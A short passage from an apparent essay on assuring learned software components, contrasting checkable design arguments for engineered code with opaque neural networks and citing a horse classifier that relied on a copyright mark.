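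Engineered software can't pass such a test in advance either. Its developers compensate with arguments about the design, for example that a value can't exceed a certain limit, and reviewers can check those arguments. Developers can argue this way about the rules and safeguards around a learned component, but much less about the network itself. A failure analysis also covers only the failures that someone thinks to list, and nobody examining a horse classifier would have listed reliance on a photographer's copyright mark.
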